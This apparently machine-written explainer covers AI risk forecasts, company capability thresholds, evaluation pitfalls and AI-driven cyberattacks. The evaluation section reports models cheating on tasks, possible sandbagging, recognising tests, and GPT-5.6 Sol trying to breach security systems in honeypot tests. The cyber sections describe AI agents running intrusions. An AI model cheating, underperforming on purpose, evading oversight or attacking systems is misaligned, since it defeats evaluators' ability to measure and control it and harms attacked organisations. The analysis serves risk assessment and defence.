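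Forecasters consider smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. If such an event occurs, both groups gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives about a 16 per cent chance of such an event by 2031, but this is only approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

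The panellists disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Government responses complicate any long-range forecast of harm. If governments believe a frightening forecast and respond well, the disaster may not happen, and the forecast will look wrong even if it was reasonable at the time.

Using AI forecasters doesn't solve these problems. The institute says one model reached parity with superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions. Questions about AI risk are often conditional, since the answer depends on how fast AI develops and what governments do. The four models' forecasts for 2050 also differ, ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent.

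### Paul Christiano's figures

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI do what its developers intend, and helped invent a training method behind modern chatbots. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He called both figures all-things-considered estimates, so they presumably allow for the responses he expects from companies and governments. He said they were subjective beliefs and that he had no model that could produce precise or stable numbers.

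To compare the two, one has to convert them into yearly risks. Risks over several years don't simply add up, because an irreversible event can only happen in a later year if it hasn't happened already. The chance of getting through the whole period is the chance of getting through each year, multiplied together. With a 4 per cent risk in the first year and an equal risk *r* in each of the other two:

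0.96 × (1 − r)² = 0.85

(1 − r)² = 0.885

r = 0.059, or about 5.9 per cent a year

Christiano's figures therefore imply that the risk rises after the first year. If it had stayed at 4 per cent a year, the three-year total would be 11.5 per cent. The 5.9 per cent is an average for years two and three, and he didn't say how the risk divides between them.

In November he sounded more alarmed, but the new statements describe different things and rest on different assumptions. The table uses transcripts of his first Hinton Lecture, given in Toronto on 9 November, and of an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published a week later as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

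| Occasion | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, September | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year | All things considered | 4% |
| Statement, September | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | All things considered | 15% |
| Lecture, November | AI takeover | 3 years | None stated | "High risk", no number |
| Lecture, November | AI takeover | None stated | Developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way | About a coin flip |
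| Interview, November | AI takeover | 1 year | None stated | More like 10% than 1% |
| Interview, November | AI takeover | 1 year | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much | Significantly more than 10% |
| Interview, November | Superintelligence | 1 year | Development does not slow | Perhaps one in three |

Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than humans at almost everything. The last row can serve as one step in a model of takeover risk, but it is not itself a probability of takeover. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year at full speed, and people then have an even chance of losing control of it, the overall chance of losing control is about 17 per cent. That fits his "significantly more than 10%", but the even chance comes from his coin-flip estimate, which doesn't specify a period.

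Only the fifth row can be compared directly with September's 4 per cent, and its wording, "more like 10% than 1%", already fits that figure, because 4 per cent is four times 1 per cent while 10 per cent is only two and a half times 4 per cent. Christiano probably did raise his estimate, though. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he had moved from 50 per cent to about two-thirds on whether AI progress would keep accelerating. If his first-year risk is now 10 per cent and the other two years are unchanged, the three-year risk is about 20 per cent, but he has given no such figure.

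Reports of the lectures and interview vary in how much of this they keep. Infobae keeps the condition on the coin flip. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, rounds the estimate in the headline but quotes Christiano's exact words below it. HeadTopics' *Paul Christiano Warns of High AI Accident Risk* drops the condition and adds a deadline, so it reports an even chance of takeover within three years. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, keeps the condition on the interview figure but adds that a significant slowdown seems unlikely, which makes the estimate read much more like a forecast. Christiano himself gave different timeframes for meaningful risk, within six to 12 months in the first lecture and, according to BetaKit (2026), within six to 18 months in the second.

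Christiano's September estimate is also far above the panel's. He put the chance of losing control of AI within three years at 15 per cent, while the median expert put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.3 per cent. Loss of control need not kill that many people, but this would explain the whole fiftyfold gap only if about one loss of control in fifty did so by 2030. Christiano thinks a takeover would be reasonably likely to kill many people, during it or shortly afterwards, so he and the median expert do seem to disagree about the danger.

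Christiano's own views have also changed a lot. In an earlier interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (Patel), he gave advanced AI a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40 per cent chance by 2040. His later estimate is one in three within a year, though he may not have had quite the same systems in mind. The speed of AI progress has given him good reason to revise his estimate, and he will probably revise it again.

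### Are these numbers worth anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use estimates of existential risk from AI at all. They argue that these estimates are guesses, because no reference class or reliable theory supports them, and that stating a guess as a number makes it seem more reliable than it is. A government that restricts open-weight models, for instance, burdens particular people and firms, and it owes them a justification they can examine.

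A good track record wouldn't show that a forecaster can estimate small risks accurately either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1 per cent. That forecaster would rate a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring higher.

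They suspect that the errors are mostly overestimates, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to forecast it. The 2022 tournament gives this some support. About 42 per cent of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. However, on the AI questions that have since been resolved, forecasters expected too little progress. That doesn't prove they underestimate the danger, but it weakens the case for a general bias towards alarm.

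The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. A comment on the tournament's announcement cites a survey in which members of the public gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An institute staff member expected the effect to be smaller among experts and superforecasters, but had no test to confirm this.

The usual reply is that governments can't avoid numbers, because every decision contains an implicit forecast, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) puts it. Suppose a $2 billion programme would remove a quarter of the risk of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. It pays for itself if the chance of the disaster is above 0.8 per cent:

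$2 billion ÷ (0.25 × $1,000 billion) = 0.008

A minister who rejects the programme because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 0.8 per cent. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, argues that if the forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they cannot show that restrictions are unnecessary either.

This reply is right, but it doesn't show that anyone's estimate of 4 or 15 per cent is accurate. A decision implies only which side of 0.8 per cent the minister is on, though often that is all that matters. If one adviser says 2 per cent and another 15, both support the programme without having to settle their disagreement. If the first instead says 0.3 per cent, they disagree about the programme too, but both would still support a version that achieved the same reduction for less than $750 million. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a public justification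 also still applies. Ministers can meet it better by explaining what would have to be true for a policy to be worthwhile than by quoting someone's probability of doom.

### What an estimate should state

An estimate needs four things before anyone can use it: the event, the period, the conditions and the source.

A probability estimate can depend more on which outcome is being forecast than on any evidence. In Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), the former OpenAI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 20 per cent and the chance of some sort of catastrophe at about 70 per cent. He gave no time period for either estimate, so nobody can convert them into yearly risks or compare them with Christiano's.

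The conditions behind an estimate are the easiest part to leave out of a summary. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarised the Delphi result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI weapons capabilities or mass harm that could kill millions. The experts had assumed that nobody would add protections against AI risks, and they also counted a $100 billion loss with no deaths as a catastrophe.

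Anyone quoting an estimate should say who made it, how and when. For example, in September 2026 Paul Christiano's personal, all-things-considered judgement was that there was a 4 per cent chance of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within the following year. "Experts say 4 per cent" would be a poor summary of that estimate.

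## Tests and thresholds that show a risk has come closer

When a company has just trained a model, it has to decide whether to use it and with which safeguards. Developers make that decision by testing the model against capability thresholds they have set. A general forecast, such as a 4 per cent chance of disaster within a year, is little help in deciding what to do with a particular model. Forecasters also use the test results, and have to bring their dates forward when a model shows an ability years before they expected it.

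### From a route to harm to a safeguard

Developers can't test for every risk, so they first choose which ones to track. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Because risks must be measurable, such a list tends to leave out a gradual loss of human influence.

For cyberattacks, the procedure goes roughly like this:

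1. Describe a route to harm. An attacker breaks into well-defended computer systems that only a few expert teams could enter before.
2. Name the ability it needs. The attacker must find flaws that the software's makers don't know about and write working attacks that use them, which security experts call zero-day exploits.
3. Build a test. Testers give the model real software on an isolated computer and count how often it succeeds.
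4. Set a threshold. OpenAI has two, High and Critical.
5. Tie a safeguard to it. OpenAI may not release a model at High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. At Critical, it also needs safeguards while the model is still in development, even if it never plans a release.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model reaches the High threshold if it can develop zero-day exploits that work remotely against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

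Whether a model meets these thresholds depends heavily on how words like "meaningfully" and "many" are interpreted. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High threshold as vague and the Critical one as extremely high. It also points out that AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates their work. For example, a model that needs an expert's help with one step in ten does not meet the first Critical condition, yet it might let that expert do the work of a whole team.

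### What the companies have promised to do

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect in February 2026, and the Anthropic rows below follow Williams and Freund's account of it.

| Company | What triggers action | What follows |
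|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High ability in biology and chemistry, cyber, or AI self-improvement | No release until safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI | Critical ability in the same areas | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons | At least the current "ASL-3" protections, which include filters, access controls and security |
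| Anthropic | High-stakes sabotage, in which a model could manipulate how its successors are trained or used | An account of the model's abilities and of how Anthropic monitors it |
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Work towards the relevant goals in a public safety roadmap, which are not binding |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level" | Review of a safety case before release |

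A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Google DeepMind row describes the September 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*. It also sets alert thresholds, meant to show when a model could reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

The biggest difference concerns cyberattacks. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed its references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category, and Anthropic's log of later changes (2026) includes no new cyber threshold up to May 2026. Anthropic can still restrict a model because of its cyber abilities, but no threshold in the policy requires it to. This omission is odd, given that Anthropic's chief executive called the cyber danger "very real" a month later.

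OpenAI is also rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) already describes a safety review before a model moves from sealed-off research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. The first review should catch dangers that arise inside the company, which a test just before release would miss.

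Thresholds can also give companies a reason not to admit crossing them. Anthropic said in version 3.0 of its policy that its old policy had discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed, because doing so would have forced it to adopt very costly protections or even pause. The new policy requires less, which makes it easier to declare a crossing honestly but also means that the declaration achieves less.

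### Having an ability and failing to rule it out

A single working exploit proves that a model can write one, but no number of failures proves that it can't. Suppose a model fails all 20 tasks in a test. If its true success rate were 13.9 per cent, it would still fail all 20 about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.139)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

By the usual statistical standard, the testers can therefore say only that the success rate is probably below 14 per cent. At a 14 per cent success rate, an attacker who made 30 independent attempts would have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the model failed all of 300 tasks, the upper limit would fall to about 1 per cent, but 300 hard, realistic tasks are expensive to build. The calculation also assumes that the tasks resemble real targets and that the testers drew out the model's full ability.

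Developers have to decide in advance what to do when a test result is unclear. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so in practice an unclear result meant stronger safeguards. That is sensible when the safeguard is a filter, because a false alarm mostly just annoys some users.

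Unclear test results have become common. By early 2026, Anthropic's biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), which made the thresholds hard to use as red lines for public agreement. In February, Anthropic also said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. A government can persuade other countries to act on a proven danger much more easily than on one that a company cannot rule out.

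### OpenAI's cyber classifications in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, under its protections for High cyber ability before it had proof that the model had reached that level. The model's system card describes this as a precaution. OpenAI had already begun to plan as though every new model could reach High.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. Staff had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026),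 such monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors.

By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. The company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Experts also set the model to work on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

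These results are strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but they match the wording of the threshold less closely. The first condition requires success against "many" critical systems, and the published evidence mostly covers browsers and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge that the ability would carry over to other systems. That judgement seems reasonable, but another company could have seen the same results and waited.

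The classification led OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and released it only to vetted customers. OpenAI had already introduced the stricter internal controls on Astra on 7 August, 25 days before it said it had proof.

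The Critical label came about seven months after the precautionary High label in February. If a hospital network had waited for the High label before starting on a protection that takes a year to put in place, the protection would have been ready about five months after the Critical label, which is too late.

Anthropic once tried to get more warning from its tests by building in a buffer, so that a model could grow sixfold in scale before it became dangerous. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict this with confidence.

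### How tests go wrong

Astra's perfect score shows one way a test can stop being useful. When a model solves every task, testers learn that it is at least that good, but not how much better it is, and the next model will get the same score. Testers then need harder tasks, which skilled people have to build and check.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, uses a scale with no fixed maximum. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate, and finds the length at which the curve passes 50 per cent. This works well if the model fails many of the longer tasks. If it completes nearly all of them, the curve passes 50 per cent beyond the longest task, so METR has to extrapolate, and a few results can change the estimate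 a lot. With only five tasks at the top of the range, one lucky success changes the success rate there by 20 percentage points.

Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. In a June 2026 post, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model older than Astra, at 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. If a framework had set a threshold at 40 hours, whether the model had crossed it would have depended entirely on the scoring rule.

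Neither figure measures the model's true ability, because a run in which the model took a forbidden shortcut doesn't show whether it could have done the work within the rules. The low figure could make the model look safer than it is, while the high one counts work the model never did. Testers should publish both, along with the number of runs in which the model cheated, because a tendency to break rules is a warning about loss of control.

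Test scores can also be too low because testers didn't try hard enough to bring out an ability. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It thought a large underestimate was unlikely, but the effect can be considerable. A model that succeeds in 10 per cent of single attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The usual sign of this problem is that the same model scores much higher when another team tests it with better tools or more computing power.

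A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote out during its tests. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging, and it also found many cases of cheating. However, such reviews work only if models write down what they are doing, and OpenAI concedes in *People must remain in control of the future* that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

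The most awkward problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Testers can check a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or make a test more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

OpenAI's "honeypot" tests offer a model a tempting chance to break the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none. Better training would explain Astra's result, but so would an ability to recognise honeypots. OpenAI built the tests with knowledge of a real incident, which probably makes them harder to spot. Even so, Astra's record in use will be better evidence than another score of zero on such tests.

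### What outside evaluators can check

For a 2026 study, Anthropic gave outside researchers from METR unusual access to the company. Over about 11 weeks, they examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR takes no payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

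Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if the pace of progress doubles across the company, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to speed up further (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A single model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet it.

METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The 95 per cent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, spans the threshold. Employees who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The large gap between that rating and METR's estimate is a good reason not to base a threshold on self-rated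 productivity.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that including the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who test only public products will therefore tend to see acceleration late.

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In the private version, it said it had plausibly exceeded two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations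 leaned towards thinking that it had not.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The policy allows this, with good reason. Benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for them will always react late. But Anthropic had kept forecasts for future models out of METR's public report, so outsiders couldn't check them.

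According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but the public still has to trust METR's findings without being able to check them fully, and METR can examine only what a company lets it see.

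Even a good evaluation of a model won't show whether its safeguards are switched on. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors over 11 months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this itself, and an outsider testing the public product would probably have missed it. The case strongly supports giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Amodei now wants, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

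OpenAI proposed on 30 November that all leading developers share a set of thresholds based on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and better models score lower. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can reliably monitor its model.

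Perplexity measures general ability, so it can't replace a test for a particular danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. For a shared threshold to work, someone outside the companies would have to run the same calculation on every model, using text that was not in any model's training data.

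## Cyberattacks and how to defend against them

Cyberattacks are the clearest near-term risk. Existing models can carry out serious attacks, OpenAI rates two of its models as Critical for that reason, and criminals and spies are using cheaper models against real organisations. Victims of the known attacks have lost data and money, but no attack has come close to being a catastrophe. People chose the targets in all of these attacks, unlike in the 2026 break-ins by agents that nobody had asked to attack.

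### How AI changes an attack

Much of the work in a cyberattack is repetitive. An attacker looks for a weak point, tests it, reads the result and tries something else. In *AI is knocking on banks' doors*, Lee Kwang-hyung describes how people now set the goal and leave much of this work to AI agents, several of which can run at once. In June 2026, five intelligence agencies warned that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and harder to stop, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Now the Threat Banks Must Plan Around* (2026).

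Speed is the easiest change to measure. Many attackers now use ARTEX, a program that connects a language model to hacking tools and splits an intrusion into tasks for several agents. An executive at CrowdStrike, an American security company, said that a person at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX can enter more than 1,500 (The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026)). That is nearly 40 times as many commands, but attackers won't necessarily succeed 40 times as often, because agents can also waste commands faster.

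An AI-run cyberattack can cost very little. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A simulated attack using 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. In one real intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. At AISI's prices, that would cost $1,190 with the Claude model or $17 with DeepSeek's. The other agents' work would add to this, but even the higher figure is probably less than a skilled hacker would charge for a few days.

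Cheaper attacks make smaller victims worth attacking. Suppose an attack by hand costs $5,000 in labour and succeeds one time in ten. The attacker breaks even only if each success brings in $50,000, so a village clinic is safe because it has too little to steal. If an attempt costs $50 and the success rate stays the same, the break-even point falls to $500.

One operator can also attack many more targets. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, observed about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in most of October. Some of that growth may reflect better detection, because analysts had just learned to recognise ARTEX.

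### From many incidents to a catastrophe

Many small attacks don't make a catastrophe if victims can recover one at a time. The danger is much greater when many victims fail together. Suppose 100 banks each have a 5 per cent chance of an outage in a given week. If the outages are independent, about five banks will be down in an average week, and the chance of 30 at once is negligible. If the outages all come from a shared supplier that has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the average is still five, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all 100 banks go down in the same week.

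Shared software creates this kind of dependence. Microsoft has attributed an attack on ConnectWise Cloud Backup to Storm-0940, a China-aligned group that used ARTEX to work faster. In several cases, the group gained privileged access to a victim's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. Losing a backup service is particularly harmful because its customers rely on it to recover from other attacks.

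Cyberattacks on power, water or hospitals can kill people directly. Many experts believe that China is gaining access to such networks so that it could disrupt them during a war, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*. It could then use access secretly gained over years to cause damage in a single day.

Payment systems also depend on confidence. In May 2026, South Korea's financial supervisor worried that simultaneous AI attacks could disrupt core services such as online banking (The Asia Business Daily, *FSS to Strengthen Response to AI Hacking Linked to 'Mythos'*). After a wave of data thefts that autumn, demand deposits at the country's five largest lenders fell from 675.5 to 655.4 trillion won in 11 days (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*). Such deposits move for many reasons,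 so the attacks may explain only part of the 3 per cent drop. Still, if customers moved even some of that money because of news about stolen contact details, they could move far more if payments stopped working for days.

According to Rai in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 12 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical protections. Because that figure includes weapons, the chance for cyberattacks alone can't be higher and is probably lower.

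### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI built a test called The Last Ones to find out whether a model could carry out a whole attack. The test simulates a company network of about 20 computers, divided into four sections. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt.

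According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level tasks, short exercises that each test a single skill and that no model could solve before April 2025. But it failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation centred on the computers that control industrial machinery. AISI cautions that this failure is only weak evidence about its skill with such machinery, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems.

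In May, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The difference between three and six could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is more convincing, because no model had completed it before.

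AISI used shorter tasks to measure how fast these abilities are growing. Like METR, it estimated the best models' time horizon, but for a success rate of 80 per cent instead of 50. From late 2024 to February 2026, that horizon doubled every 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, but the margin is uncertain because only six of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them.

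The biggest limitation is that nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the models paid no penalty for setting off alarms. With a 30 per cent success rate and ten independent attempts, an attacker has a 97 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Now suppose that half of all failed attempts alert a defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. However many attempts the attacker makes, the chance of ever succeeding is

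0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46

The detection rate of one half is only an illustration, but it shows why the test results don't apply directly to a well-guarded bank. AISI claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, though many real organisations have networks like that.

### Real attacks, from 2025 to autumn 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in only for a few decisions. Only a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic had unusually good evidence because the attackers used its own product, but outsiders could check little of it.

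The attacks on South Korean financial firms came to light on 30 September 2026, when Shinhan Bank discovered a theft of loan application data. By mid-October, regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 leaked records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The records included names and resident registration numbers, but regulators found no sign that the attackers had taken account or card numbers.

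The evidence that AI was involved in the Korean attacks is good but incomplete. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that investigators found traces of ARTEX. CrowdStrike later said the attacks were probably the work of one person based in China. Early on, though, the head of the financial regulator said only that he could not rule out AI (*South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks*, The Straits Times). It remains unclear how much the AI did at each firm.

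Official advisories on 3 and 4 November warned that people using AI agents had broken into financial firms in India and made unauthorised transfers worth crores (tens of millions) of rupees, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers*. The attackers sometimes struck at weekends and on holidays, when fewer staff were watching. They also returned to firms that had acted on earlier warnings. In several of these cases, the firms had not fully fixed the original weaknesses, according to ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns Banks, NBFCs, Fintechs As AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' Cyberattacks Escalate* (2026).

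The broadest campaign began on 17 October. A China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA used ARTEX, mostly with a DeepSeek model, against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and telecoms companies, in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers continued to operate inside nine of them after breaking in. It also told a reporter that the group had compromised about 140, but that figure includes intrusions in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence.

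People were still in charge of that campaign. An operator gave the agents instructions in Chinese, and a Google threat analyst saw no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement. He described the campaign as a warning shot from unsophisticated attackers, which suggests that skilled attackers could do much more with the same tools.

### How long defenders have before open models catch up

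As long as open-weight models trail closed ones, defenders have time to repair their systems. In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched a closed model from seven months earlier, but AISI considers that evidence weaker because it has only a few such networks.

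Suppose that a new closed model can find and exploit flaws in a large set of computer systems, and that every two months the owners repair half of the systems still exposed. This rate is illustrative and keeps the arithmetic simple. After *t* months, the share still exposed is (1/2) raised to the power *t*/2, which is 25 per cent at four months and about 9 per cent at seven.

The result depends heavily on the assumption, as two other cases show:

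| Months since the closed model's release | Half repaired every 2 months | Half repaired every 4 months | Half repaired every 2 months, but a tenth can never be repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 7 | 9% | 30% | 18% |
| 10 | 3% | 18% | 13% |

The last column is probably the most realistic in form, though its exact numbers may not be. South Korea's inspectors found that some firms poorly supervised systems that manufacturers no longer supported, and such systems may never get another patch. The third row represents the longest gap that AISI measured in 2025. At the faster repair rate, shortening the gap from ten months to four multiplies the number of exposed systems by eight.

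Even if only 9 per cent of organisations are exposed, an attacker who tries 30 at random has a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one that is. Repairs therefore reduce the number of victims, and the chance that many fail together, much faster than they reduce the chance that at least one attack succeeds.

The gap may also be longer for the biggest advances in ability. A gap of four to seven months after Mythos Preview's announcement would end between August and November 2026, but AISI warned that its estimate did not predict when open models would match Mythos Preview. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the summer, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint UK–US test of turning software flaws into working attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In the Harvard Gazette, Casper expected an open model with the cyber abilities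 of the later Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. Defenders should still plan for the shorter gap.

### What each protection can do

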